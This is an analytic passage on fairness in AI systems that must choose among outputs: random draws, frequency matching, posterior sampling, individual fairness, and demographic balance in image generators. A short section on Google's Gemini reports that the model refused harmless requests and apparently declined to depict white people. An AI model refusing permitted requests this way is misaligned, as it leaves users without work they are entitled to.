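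### One answer can contain every view

The main condition for a fair lottery is that someone has to lose, as when Ann and Bryant couldn't share the kidney. That condition is missing for views about car-free streets, because the model can explain all three positions and add that about half the residents hold the first, 30% the second and 20% the third. This also tells the user far more than a single random answer would, and the measurements suggest that current models are better at stating shares than at giving answers in those proportions.

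Setting out every view risks false balance, because a reader may take three equally long descriptions to mean that the three views are equally well supported. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they noted in 2024 that models struggled with this. Readers can question even an imperfect estimate more easily than a random draw they know nothing about.

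For most advice, then, a lottery is unnecessary. The objection loses its force when a response has room for only one view.

#### Very short answers

Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton pluralism requires long answers and that short ones may need another approach. If a user asks a voice assistant to name the best film of the 1990s in a few words, it can't discuss every candidate. Drawing at random from the acceptable answers would at least keep it from recommending the same film to everyone. For a serious political question, though, a brief statement that people disagree is better than a random verdict.

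#### Forced verdicts

Sometimes a model must say yes or no. Suppose a forum uses a model to decide whether posts break its rule against insults, and 60% of its human moderators would remove a certain kind of joke while 40% would keep it. A maximal lottery would remove all of these posts. Random dictatorship would remove 60% of them, so two people who posted the same joke could be treated differently.

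Saunders considers a related objection, that voting by lot could produce an incoherent set of decisions. He replies that majority rule can too, since different majorities may vote for lower taxes, more spending on schools and more spending on defence when the budget allows only two of these. This is a fair reply for legislatures but less convincing for the forum, where majority rule would treat identical posts alike. A lottery makes more sense there if the moderators' preferences form a cycle, and even then the forum could draw once and apply the result to every similar post.

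#### Actions

The case for a draw is strongest when an action affects several people who want different things. Saunders mentions friends choosing a restaurant. Suppose an AI agent books dinner every week for five friends, three who always prefer Thai food and two who always prefer Indian. A compromise restaurant might please nobody, and majority rule would mean Thai food every week. If the agent draws one friend's vote each time, the two who prefer Indian food can expect it about four weeks in ten. All five have a claim because they will all eat the dinner. They also can't get a different dinner by asking again, as they could with a chatbot's answer.

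The agent could also have the group take turns, which would guarantee the two friends four dinners out of ten. Saunders thinks turn-taking is impractical in politics because groups change and would compete to have their turn when something important came up. These problems matter less when the same five friends eat together each time, so the draw is mainly useful when the group keeps changing.

All of these voting rules assume that several people have to live with one decision. If only one of the friends is having dinner, the other four have no claim to a vote, and their preferences matter only as evidence of what that person might like.

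## Guessing what one person wants: a fair chance or a fair result

An agent that books dinner for one person can be right or wrong about what that person wants, and the same is true of many underspecified requests. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor may have a different kind of doctor in mind from most people who send the same words. The requests look identical, so the model has to handle them by the same rule. If it always produces the kind most people want, the others get the wrong picture every time. Choosing the kind at random gives everyone some chance of the right picture, but more of the pictures are wrong overall.

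### The restored photograph of Barack Obama

The program PULSE makes a sharp picture of a face from a blurred one. In June 2020, soon after an easy-to-run version appeared online, a user gave it a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported that PULSE also made the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white.

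No program can recover detail that pixelation has destroyed. PULSE instead searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate, looking for one that would match the input if pixelated. The artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge that millions of faces would probably pass this test and that all of them are equally "correct". But only one of them is the face of the person in the photograph, whereas a picture of an invented CEO has no real face to match.

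PULSE's developers thought the bias probably came from the photographs used to train StyleGAN. In Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI’s Racial Bias Problem*, they said the photographs came from Flickr and were more diverse than another common collection, in which nearly 90% of the faces are white. Klingemann suspected PULSE's search instead. Using the same StyleGAN model and the same blurred picture, he got more varied faces just by starting the search from different random points.

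Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, explained how the search can make matters worse even when the data are accurate. Suppose that 80% of a set of animal pictures show dogs and 20% show cats, and that a certain blurred picture is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it shows a dog is

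$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The blurred picture looks more like a cat, but dogs outnumber cats four to one, so "dog" is still the better guess. "Cat" becomes the better guess only if the evidence favours a cat by more than four to one. If no blurred picture is that clear, a program that maximizes accuracy will produce a dog every time, and cats, which make up 20% of the animals, will never appear in the output.

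The researchers tested this on real pictures. They trained StyleGAN on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then reduced pictures of 500 other dogs and 125 other cats to 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE made most of its errors on the rarer animal. It turned 101 of the 125 cats into dogs (about 80%) but only 10 of the 500 dogs into cats (2%). When the researchers reversed the proportions, it got 123 of 125 dogs wrong and only one of 500 cats.

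### Drawing in proportion to the evidence

What would a fair restoration look like? Jalal and colleagues compare three standards:

- **Representation demographic parity:** every group has the same chance of coming out as itself. If 70% of dogs stay dogs, 70% of cats must stay cats.
- **Proportional representation:** each group's share of the outputs equals its share of the originals. If 20% of the originals are cats, 20% of the outputs must be cats.
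- **Conditional proportional representation:** the shares also match for every single blurred picture. If a picture has a two-thirds probability of showing a dog, the program must produce a dog two thirds of the time.

The first two standards conflict whenever one group is a majority and the program can't always tell the groups apart. Suppose 80% of the inputs are dogs and the program gets each kind of animal right with probability $r$. The share of dogs in the output is then $0.8r + 0.2(1 - r)$, which equals 0.8 only if the program never makes a mistake ($r = 1$).

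The third standard requires randomness, and posterior sampling meets it. This method draws a picture at random, and each picture's chance of being drawn equals the probability that it is the original, given what is still visible. It is a form of frequency matching that counts only the originals that could have produced this blur.

Posterior sampling doesn't need a list of groups, because it draws whole pictures. For any blurred input, the output is as likely as the original to show a cat, a tabby or an animal with one ear up. Jalal and colleagues prove that posterior sampling is the only method that meets the third standard for every possible grouping. Nobody has to decide whether South Asian and East Asian people form one group or two, a decision that changes the odds under equal weighting.

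That decision also affects whether a program meets the first standard. Suppose that White, South Asian and East Asian people each have a 70% chance of coming out as members of their own group, and that 10% of the people in each Asian group come out as members of the other. Then 80% of Asian people come out as Asian, but only 70% of White people come out as White. The program treats the three groups equally but favors Asian people over White people when the two Asian groups are counted as one. Only a program that never confused the two Asian groups could meet the standard under both groupings.

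Posterior sampling still makes mistakes, but on average it turns as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats. In the test with 8 by 8 pixels, it got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. Compared with PULSE, it got 31 fewer cats wrong but 49 more dogs wrong, so total errors rose from 111 to 129. Because there were four times as many dogs as cats, an even split of errors still meant a much higher error rate for cats, 56% compared with 12% for dogs.

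Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller of two groups always has the higher error rate under this method. A developer can equalize the rates by sampling as if the groups were equally common, but this again requires naming the groups. None of the three standards covers quality, so a program could meet all three and still draw every cat badly.

The researchers also restored human faces, and posterior sampling preserved people's features better than PULSE did. That comparison is less informative than the animal test because the two methods used different image generators, while in the animal test both used the same kind.

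### Who gets the right answer

The wording of a request may give the model no clue about which kind of user sent it. Suppose 100 people send the same request, 80 wanting output A and 20 wanting output B.

| Rule | Right for those who want A | Right for those who want B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Frequency matching | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Equal weighting | 50% | 50% | 50% |

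The 68% is the chance that the draw matches the user's wish (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In a very similar case from the animal experiment, the researchers reduced each picture to a single pixel, which left almost no information. Posterior sampling should then have got about 100 cats and 100 dogs wrong, and it got 102 and 106 wrong.

Compared with the best guess, frequency matching gives the right output to four more people who want B and 16 fewer who want A. Equal weighting gives it to ten more who want B and 40 fewer who want A. Under either method, those who want B have a chance of getting it, which Broome would count as a surrogate satisfaction of their claim.

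#### Trying again

Jalal and colleagues point out that randomness also lets dissatisfied users run the program again until they get a result that represents them. If each try succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, a user needs $1/q$ tries on average. Under frequency matching, that is 1.25 tries for someone who wants A and five for someone who wants B. About a third of those who want B will still not have it after five tries, and about 11% after ten.

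Frequency matching takes an average of 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 tries across all users. Equal weighting also takes two tries on average, whichever output the user wants. So frequency matching saves no effort overall, and people with unusual wishes need more tries. Odds of two to one in favour of A minimize the average, at 1.8 tries.

A system that doesn't repeat itself does better than any of these. If it gives everyone A first and gives B to anyone who asks again, users who want A need one try and those who want B need two, for an average of 1.2 tries. The chance to retry is therefore a weak argument for random draws when there are only a few options and the system can tell that a user is asking again.

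Randomizing also helps only users who can recognize the right answer. People could see that PULSE had got Obama's face wrong, but someone restoring a blurred photograph of a stranger can't know when to stop generating new versions.

### Why a fixed answer can be best

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan prove that a model that accounts for inequality among its users still doesn't need to draw at random, which seems to contradict Jalal and colleagues.

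Their proof uses a simplified model of users. Suppose a tourist wants a plan with $n$ stops, each of which can be a museum or a restaurant. Tourists come in two types. With probability $\alpha$, a tourist starts out wanting restaurants at every stop, and otherwise museums at every stop. Each of these preferences then flips with probability $p$, which is less than one half, so that a museum lover may still want one good dinner. The system knows these probabilities but not the tourist's type. It asks about $k$ of the stops and guesses the rest. If $B$ of its guesses are wrong, the tourist's benefit is

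$$U = n - k - B$$

Answering a question therefore costs the tourist as much as one wrong guess. To judge a policy for all tourists together, Park and colleagues use the welfare function

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E\left[U^{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $E$ means the average over users and outcomes, and $\gamma$ (gamma) measures how much the planner dislikes inequality. At $\gamma = 0$, only the average benefit counts. At $\gamma = 2$, raising someone's benefit from 1 to 2 counts six times as much as raising it from 3 to 4. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, only the people who are worst off matter.

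The argument against drawing is that it can't achieve a higher welfare score than always giving the better plan. Suppose that, after hearing the same answers, the system gives one plan 70% of the time and another 30%. Its welfare score is then 0.7 times the score of always giving the first plan plus 0.3 times the score of always giving the second. This weighted average can't be higher than the larger of the two scores, and it equals the larger score only if the plans are tied. This is true for every value of $\gamma$.

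The result depends on the order of the calculation. Park and colleagues work out the value of what each person actually receives and then take the average. We could instead average each person's benefit over the possible draws first, then apply the aversion to inequality to those averages. To see how much the order matters in the 80/20 case, let the right output be worth 4 and the wrong one 1, with $\gamma = 2$. The table converts each score into the benefit that would be equally good if everyone received it, which makes the scores easier to read.

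| Rule | Judged by results | Judged by chances |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Frequency matching | 2.04 | 2.78 |
| Equal weighting | 1.60 | 2.50 |

Under frequency matching, 68 people end up with 4 and 32 with 1, and the many low results lower the first score. The second score starts from people's expected results: 3.4 for those who want A and 1.6 for those who want B. These are much less unequal than the 4 and 1 that the best guess gives the two groups.

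If the planner doesn't mind inequality at all, the best guess is better under both ways of judging, with an average benefit of 3.4 against 3.04 for frequency matching. So the case for frequency matching assumes both that inequality among users matters and that people's chances are part of what the rule distributes.

### Diamond's coin and Harsanyi's reply

Economists call these standards ex ante and ex post, according to whether we consider people's preferences before or after the draw resolves the uncertainty (Mongin and Pivato 2018). The dispute between them goes back to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. He assumed that individuals and society both follow the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual benefits.

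In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected with an example much like Ann and Bryant's. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin to decide who gets it. One of Harsanyi's rules, the independence axiom, implies that if the two outcomes are equally good, the coin toss is no better than giving the good to the first citizen. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second citizen a fair chance.

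As with the kidney, the toss changes the chances but doesn't make any possible result better. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, defend Diamond by replacing the independence axiom with weaker rules that favour the toss. One of their example welfare functions multiplies the two people's expected benefits. If the good is worth 1, giving it to one person outright scores 1 × 0 = 0 and a fair toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼. Multiplying the actual benefits would give 0 in both cases.

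One objection is that a government which values equal chances could never stop tossing, because as soon as the first citizen wins, the chances are 1 and 0 again and it should toss again. Epstein and Segal answer that a sensible government remembers the first toss. Both citizens had their chance and the first one won, so their claims are no longer equal.

This is a good answer for two people who took part in the same toss, but it is less convincing for a user who just wants a picture. If the draw comes out as B, there is still an 80% chance that this user wants A, so keeping to the draw means giving them an output that is probably wrong. The draw may be part of a fair policy towards all users, but nobody else needs this particular picture to be B.

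Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a natural lottery has already taken place, and asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". In the 80/20 case, this argument favours the best guess. Someone who didn't yet know what they would want would choose the best guess, because it gives them an 80% chance of satisfaction, compared with 68% under frequency matching.

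Epstein and Segal accept that a natural lottery can be enough, since their argument requires some randomization but not necessarily an artificial kind. They leave open when society should treat a natural lottery as sufficient. For users of a model, the answer probably depends on whether the same people keep losing. If one person wants an unusual tree today and another wants an unusual chair tomorrow, a model that always makes its best guess gives everyone the right output about 80% of the time. But if the minority wish correlates with a person's ethnicity or income, the same people lose every time, as at the school that always admitted the white child.

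### Trivial, repeated and grave requests

Park and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree but doesn't say what kind of tree. A wrong tree does little harm, and no obvious group of people would always get the wrong one. Judging by results makes sense here, so the system should use its best guess. Choosing the tree at random would disappoint more people without correcting any lasting disadvantage.

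Chances matter more when the same person makes many requests, because they then largely determine the results. Suppose someone who always wants B makes 100 requests. The best guess never satisfies this person, while frequency matching does so about 20 times. Over that many requests, the two kinds of user receive roughly their expected benefits of 3.4 and 1.6 on average. Frequency matching then scores about 2.78 and the best guess 2.50, even when judged by results.

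This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, because taking turns, with B every fifth time, would produce the same averages without randomness. Remembering the user would be better still, because after one correction the system could give this person B every time.

An informal survey shows how much accuracy a system can lose by ignoring what it knows about a user. For *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, Snyder collected images from users who had asked ChatGPT's then new image generator to picture them at work, using everything it knew about them. Black women appeared in 43% of the images, nearly all of them in their thirties, although only about 5% of the people who sent in images were Black women of that age. About 20% of the senders, or around 225 people, were Asian, but only about 15 images showed anyone East or South Asian.

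The participants were volunteers who had seen a social media post, so the percentages may not apply to users in general. A random draw matched to the makeup of these 1,125 people would have produced about 225 pictures of Asian people, but if it ignored who was asking, only about 45 of those would have gone to Asian users. According to Snyder, many people had already shared photographs of themselves with ChatGPT. Using those photographs would have helped them far more than any choice of odds.

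Suppose a hospital uses a model to translate what patients say. One patient uses a word that refers to one medicine in 80% of cases and to another in the remaining 20%, and confusing the two is dangerous. Always guessing the more common meaning endangers 20 of every hundred patients who use the word, while frequency matching endangers 32. If the 20 all speak the same dialect, always guessing the more common meaning is seriously unfair to them because it fails every one. But frequency matching still fails 16 of them, along with 16 other patients, and it would be hard to justify to the additional patients it harms. The hospital should ask the patient what the word means.

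Sometimes there is nobody to ask, as when the police have only a blurred photograph of a suspect. Any single sharp face that a program generated from it would be misleading, whether it was the most probable face or one drawn at random, because neither is evidence of what the suspect looks like.

That leaves fairly few cases in which a fair chance is a good reason to choose at random. These are cases where the request matters to the user, the same group would otherwise keep losing, and the system can neither learn what the user wants nor show more than one output.

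### Alternatives to drawing

#### Mixed outputs

A planner who judges by results and dislikes inequality can include something for each type of user in one output. Suppose 80% of tourists want only museums, 20% want only restaurants, and the plan has four stops. Four museums would give the museum group a benefit of 4 and the restaurant group 0. Three museums and a restaurant would give them 3 and 1. A system could match those benefits on average by picking an all-museum plan with 75% probability and an all-restaurant plan with 25%. But every tourist would then get either 4 or 0, while the mixed plan guarantees the museum group 3 and the restaurant group 1.

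Park and colleagues show that the best mix depends on how much weight is given to avoiding inequality. In one example, a plan has ten stops, there are two equally common types of tourist, and one tourist has chosen a museum in three of four questions. If only the average counts, the system should fill the other six stops with museums. If only the worst-off users count, it should add four museums and two restaurants, because this makes the tourist least likely to dislike all six. A tourist who disliked all six would want the opposite at each stop, and so five museums and five restaurants in total, which is the rarest combination when most people lean clearly one way.

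Mixing makes the majority worse off. In the four-stop example, 80 people lose one stop each so that 20 people can gain one. Mixing also works only if the parts of an output are useful separately. Half of a good itinerary is worth having, but an email that alternates between polite and blunt sentences may suit nobody, and a single pronoun can't be divided into parts.

#### Questions

Asking is often better, though not always for the average user. Suppose again that 80% of tourists want only museums and 20% want only restaurants. One question reveals which a tourist wants but lowers the value of the plan by one unit, so everyone gets $n - 1$ from a plan with $n$ stops. Without the question, the best guess gives an average of $0.8n$. The question raises the average only if the plan has more than five stops. For a plan with four stops, the average is 3.2 without the question and 3 with it, so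 a system that maximizes the average will ask nothing and give the minority a plan with nothing they like. Asking would leave each majority user one unit worse off and each minority user three units better off.

More questions aren't always fairer. If the system asks about every stop, everyone is equal, but no one benefits. In one of Park and colleagues' calculations, with 25 preferences and a 10% chance that each one flips, the best number of questions rises from four to six as $\gamma$ goes from 2 to 5, then falls to two at $\gamma = 10$. When aversion to inequality is that strong, the main concern is to avoid leaving any user with no benefit. Asking fewer questions helps because the system then guesses more preferences and is less likely to get them all wrong.

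They also tried their method on the preferences of 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and the system had to work out which kinds each person liked. The penalty for each question was 0.3 of the value of a correct guess. Four questions gave the best average result. The best number rose to nine at $\gamma = 5$ and to ten at $\gamma = 10$, where the system asked about every kind.

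These numbers are hard to reconcile with the set-up, however. A system that asked nothing and guessed that each person liked none of the ten kinds would be wrong twice per person, giving everyone a benefit of 8, compared with 7 if it asked all ten questions. Since everyone likes exactly two kinds, nine answers always reveal the tenth. The test illustrates how aversion to inequality can justify asking more questions, but it is weak evidence for how many to ask.

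Real users also differ in how much questions bother them, which Park and colleagues acknowledge their model leaves out. Some questions are intrusive. A tourist may be happy to say which of two restaurants looks better but not to reveal their income. This is one reason the questions in the model are about individual details rather than a person's type.

#### Several outputs

In the 80/20 case, showing both A and B satisfies everyone without the system having to ask which one they want. Google Translate does this with gender. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Google's system used to give a single translation, typically "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. In *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, Kuczmarski (2018) announced that the system would start showing both.

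The first version took a lot of computation to run. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, explains that one model first had to detect whether a sentence left gender open, as about 10% of Turkish queries did. The software then generated a feminine, a masculine and an unmarked translation, and showed the feminine and masculine ones only if they differed in nothing but gender. If one used "really" and the other "actually", the user saw a single translation, as before. The system found only about 60% of the sentences that should have had two translations.

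*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a later method that makes one translation first and then rewrites it with the other gender. For Turkish, the share of unwarranted gender choices that the system eliminated rose from 60% to 95%. When the system showed both translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

Gaps remained in other languages after the first launch. The translation news site Slator quoted a researcher, Vanmassenhove, who noted that "I am a nurse" was still translated as feminine in French and Spanish, and "I am a surgeon" as masculine. The original pairs also offered only masculine and feminine forms, and Johnson left non-binary gender for later.

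Two translations are easy to read, but the number of outputs grows quickly when a request leaves several details open. Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups allow 30 different doctors, so the system has to select a few.

Independent draws are a poor way to include a less likely output B, since two draws at odds of 80/20 would include it only 36% of the time. If the system can show four outputs, it will satisfy the most people by showing the four that users most often want. Suppose 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of users want each of five outputs. The first three should always appear, and the fourth place can go to either of the last two. Either way, 90% of users will find what they want. Choosing between the last two at random gives both of the smallest groups a chance without lowering that percentage.

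## Fairness to one user and fairness across all outputs

If a system shows every user the same three outputs and draws the fourth at random, two people who send the same request may see different sets, but they have the same chance of seeing any given set. This is equal treatment under the best-known definition of individual fairness in computer science, which compares people's chances rather than their outcomes.

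### Similar people, similar odds

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed this definition for decisions such as whom a university admits or which credit card a bank advertises to whom. A decision rule $M$ gives each person $x$ a distribution $M(x)$ over the possible outcomes, and the system then draws an outcome from it. The rule is fair if, for every two people $x$ and $y$,

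$$D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y)$$

The right-hand side, $d(x, y)$, measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, from 0 to 1. The left-hand side measures how different their odds are, for instance by total variation distance. If there are only two outcomes, total variation distance is the difference between their chances of getting one of them.

Suppose a university scores applicants out of 100 and treats each point as a distance of 0.01. If an applicant with 80 points has a 70% chance of a place, one with 70 points must have a chance between 60% and 80%. A fixed cutoff breaks this rule because applicants with 80 and 79 points, only 0.01 apart, could have chances of 100% and 0%. The partial lottery that Jain and colleagues proposed for hiring also breaks it, because it still has a cutoff at the bottom. A university that admits some applicants and rejects others can avoid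 random draws only if everyone it admits is at the maximum distance from everyone it rejects.

Total variation treats the difference between a 0% and a 5% chance as the same as the difference between a 50% and a 55% chance. Dwork and colleagues also consider a measure based on ratios, which makes the distance between 0% and 5% infinite. Under this measure, if one person has any chance of an outcome, everyone else must have some chance of it too. This is close to Broome's view that people with weaker claims should keep some chance.

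This depends on who decides how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues want the distances to be public, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization could set them. The university may then use whichever rule best serves its aims, as long as the rule meets the condition.

An image generator trivially meets the condition, because everyone who sends the prompt "a CEO" to the same model with the same settings gets an image drawn from the same distribution. The left-hand side is therefore 0, however different the users are. Dwork and colleagues note that giving everyone the same distribution always satisfies their definition. A generator that shows every CEO as a man would therefore satisfy it, as would one that shows half of them as women.

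The condition does constrain systems that treat users differently. In the preliminary test by Zheng and colleagues, one model's share of women was 25 percentage points higher for English prompts than for Chinese ones. That is a distance of 0.25 between the output distributions for people who may want the same thing. It is fair only if the difference in prompt language is large enough to justify it, perhaps because readers in different countries expect different characters.

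The corresponding standard for groups is statistical parity, which requires the people who receive an outcome to have the same make-up as the whole population. Dwork and colleagues think this isn't enough by itself. A company could meet it by accepting badly chosen members of a minority, perhaps to make dealing with that minority look like a mistake.

In university admissions, individual fairness and statistical parity both concern the applicants, who face the odds and are counted in the group shares. In image generation, individual fairness concerns the users, while statistical parity concerns the groups shown in the pictures, and a woman who objects to the male CEOs may never have sent a request. Each user also gets only one draw, so the share of women exists only across thousands of users, who don't see one another's pictures.

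### Where a stereotype does its harm

Suppose two users each ask an image generator for a CEO and receive the same picture of a man in a grey suit. One user's generator always makes CEOs men, and the other's makes half of them women. Any harm seems to lie in the first generator's pattern of outputs, since the two pictures are identical and a man in a grey suit is hard to see as harmful in itself. A racist caricature is offensive however rarely a generator produces it, so it doesn't belong in the acceptable set at any probability.

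Perhaps the harm lies in the pattern across outputs, but a pattern can change the expectations only of people who encounter it. Suppose 1,000 people each look at ten generated pictures of CEOs, and half of all the pictures show women. Everyone might see a mixture, or 500 people might see ten men while the other 500 see ten women. If pictures do harm by shaping what viewers expect, we need to know what each viewer sees as well as the overall share.

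How much the difference matters depends on how pictures affect beliefs. Each picture of a man might make a viewer slightly more likely to expect a CEO to be male, and each picture of a woman might shift that expectation back by the same amount. If harm is proportional to these shifts, the two cases do the same harm on average, and each picture causes a small part of it. But if viewers ignore two or three pictures and start to generalize after ten, the second case is much worse.

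People also see pictures that others have generated, on websites and in advertisements, alongside ordinary photographs, so the share across all users can affect even someone who has never used a generator. That share is only a rough guide to the harm, because it counts a picture that a user deleted at once the same as one on a billboard.

The complaint about respect is different again, because a rule that makes every CEO a man treats women as unfit for the job even if the generator has produced only one picture. But if 100,000 users each ask a generator with even odds for ten CEOs, about 98 of them will get only men. Those users have seen the same thing as users of the biased generator, and the effect on their expectations is presumably the same, although nobody can object to the odds.

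### OpenAI's figures for gender

Developers can measure both the overall share and the variety that a single prompt produces. OpenAI did so for the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 and published the results in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks and tests. OpenAI compared the generator with its predecessor, DALL·E 3, using prompts that asked either for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", or for a group, such as three construction workers.

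| | Male | Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, DALL·E 3 | 86% | 35% | 0.17 |
| One person, new generator | 79% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Group, DALL·E 3 | 61% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Group, new generator | 56% | 100% | 0.95 |

As in *GRADE*, an entropy of 0 means that every picture falls into the same category and 1 means an even spread.

The 79% combines all the prompts for one person, so it can't show whether the variety lies within prompts or between them.

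The 46% is only an indirect measure of variety, because a prompt counts as varied if even one picture in 20 differs from the rest. If a prompt produces a man 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 pictures show men is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The prompt therefore counts as varied about 64% of the time, although someone who sends it once will almost certainly get a man. The measure also can't distinguish moderate imbalance from none, since a prompt with odds of 79 to 21 would count as varied 99% of the time and a prompt with even odds practically always.

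More than half of the prompts produced only one gender in 20 tries. If every prompt had matched the overall odds of 79 to 21, about 99% of them would have produced both men and women.

The entropy supports the same conclusion. A 79/21 split has an entropy of about 0.74, far above the reported 0.27. OpenAI's wording suggests that it calculated the entropy for each prompt and then took the average. If so, differences between prompts account for 0.47 of the 0.74, nearly two thirds, and variety within prompts accounts for the other 0.27. A single prompt with an entropy of 0.27 would produce one gender about 95% of the time.

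A hypothetical set of 100 prompts can reproduce all three figures. Suppose 36 prompts always produce a man, 15 always produce a woman, and 49 produce a man 87% of the time. Then 79% of the pictures show men, about 46 prompts produce both genders in 20 tries, and the average entropy is 0.27. Other sets would fit just as well. In this set, a user who sends one of the first 51 prompts gets the same gender on every try, and no prompt produces men and women in the overall ratio of 79 to 21.

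Race varied more within prompts. In pictures of one person, 67% of the people looked white, compared with 90% for DALL·E 3, and 85% of the prompts gave more than one race in 20 tries. The overall shares have an entropy of about 0.53, where an even spread over OpenAI's seven categories would score 1. The reported entropy within prompts was 0.36, so if it is on the same scale, about two thirds of the variety was within prompts.

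OpenAI states that its data don't imply a single correct balance. It wants the generator to show a relevant range of people for each request, and eventually to adapt that range to the user's location. Users in Lagos and Oslo who entered the same prompt would then have different odds of seeing a given group of people, so Dwork's condition would apply to them, and somebody would have to decide how large a difference in odds their locations justify.

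### Equal shares, unequal depictions

Even if a generator draws men and women at the right odds for every prompt, it may depict one group worse than the other. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, tested this with image models that generate faces and language models that write biographies in the style of Wikipedia. They discarded surplus outputs until the shares of men and women matched the target, and then scored each gender separately on two measures:

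- **Precision** is the share of the model's outputs that fall within the range of real examples, so it roughly measures realism.
- **Recall** is the share of real examples that fall within the range of the model's outputs, so it roughly measures variety.

The gaps between men and women reached 3.2 percentage points in precision and 7.7 in recall for faces, and about 25 and 15 points for biographies. In most cases, the outputs for women were more realistic but less varied than those for men. A reader might therefore find each woman's biography convincing, even though the biographies together covered less of the range of real women's lives. Similarly, in Snyder's collection of ChatGPT pictures, Black women appeared often but were nearly all in their thirties.

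A good overall score can hide such a gap. When each group's share of a model's outputs matches its share of the real data, the overall distance between outputs and data is the average of the groups' distances, weighted by their shares. In an example by Vérine and colleagues with two equal groups, an overall distance of 1 could mean that both groups have a distance of about 1, or that one has a distance of 0.02 and the other 1.98.

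They therefore propose equalized generative treatment, a standard that requires the distances for any two groups to be nearly the same. Like Broome's theory of fairness, this standard is purely comparative, so a model that depicts everyone equally badly meets it.

Concentrating training on whichever group the model currently serves worst narrowed the gaps most consistently. For one face model, this reduced the gap in the combined score for precision and recall from 2.2 points to 0.3. But recall for the better-served group fell from 91.7% to 86.6%, so the groups became more equal partly because the model depicted one of them with less variety. The results for biographies were weaker, and with one Llama model the combined gap fell only from 40.4 points to 35.1.

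Changing the odds of a draw wouldn't help here. Women would appear more or less often, but the model would still depict them in the same narrow way.

### The Gemini pictures

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and had apparently refused to generate white people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke".

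In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

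Google's goal was reasonable for the requests that Raghavan mentions. Football players can be of any ethnicity, so a request for a picture of them leaves ethnicity open. A request for German soldiers in 1943 doesn't mention race either, but the historical context largely determines it. The acceptable set is therefore much smaller, and a random draw over all ethnic groups will often produce a picture outside it. Unlike the man in the grey suit, a Black Nazi soldier in a supposedly historical scene is recognizably wrong in a single picture, without comparison to other outputs.

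Even a developer with a target for all soldiers combined wouldn't have to change the historical ones. Suppose the target is for 30% of soldiers to be Black, and 100 out of 1,000 requests are for German soldiers in 1943. The generator could leave those 100 alone and make a third of the other 900 Black, which gives 300 out of 1,000. But the odds for a modern soldier would then depend on how many other users asked for soldiers from the Second World War, which would be strange. It makes more sense to set a target for each kind of request.

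Context can also make a detail unlikely without ruling it out. Mississippi sent two Black senators to Washington in the 1870s, so a picture of a Black senator from that decade isn't an error, but a generator that drew half the senators as Black would misrepresent the period.

OpenAI's addendum tests for this problem with prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which the generator should show no variation. The new generator's pictures had the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. A generator that varied everything would do well on OpenAI's measures of variety but fail this test, while one that always used the same default could do the reverse.

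The user's instructions take priority over these considerations. Raghavan writes that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. OpenAI's policy is to follow such instructions even when the result is historically inaccurate, so a user who asks for a Black Viking should get one. By the same reasoning, a developer can't correct uneven racial representation across all outputs by having the system refuse requests for white people. The system can still vary details the user leaves open, such as the breed of the veterinarian's dog.

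### Balancing a series or a group

A user who asks for ten pictures of engineers can see whether the engineers vary. Randomizing each picture independently doesn't guarantee that they will, just as ten coin tosses don't guarantee five heads. A system that keeps count of what it has already shown can prevent a lopsided series.

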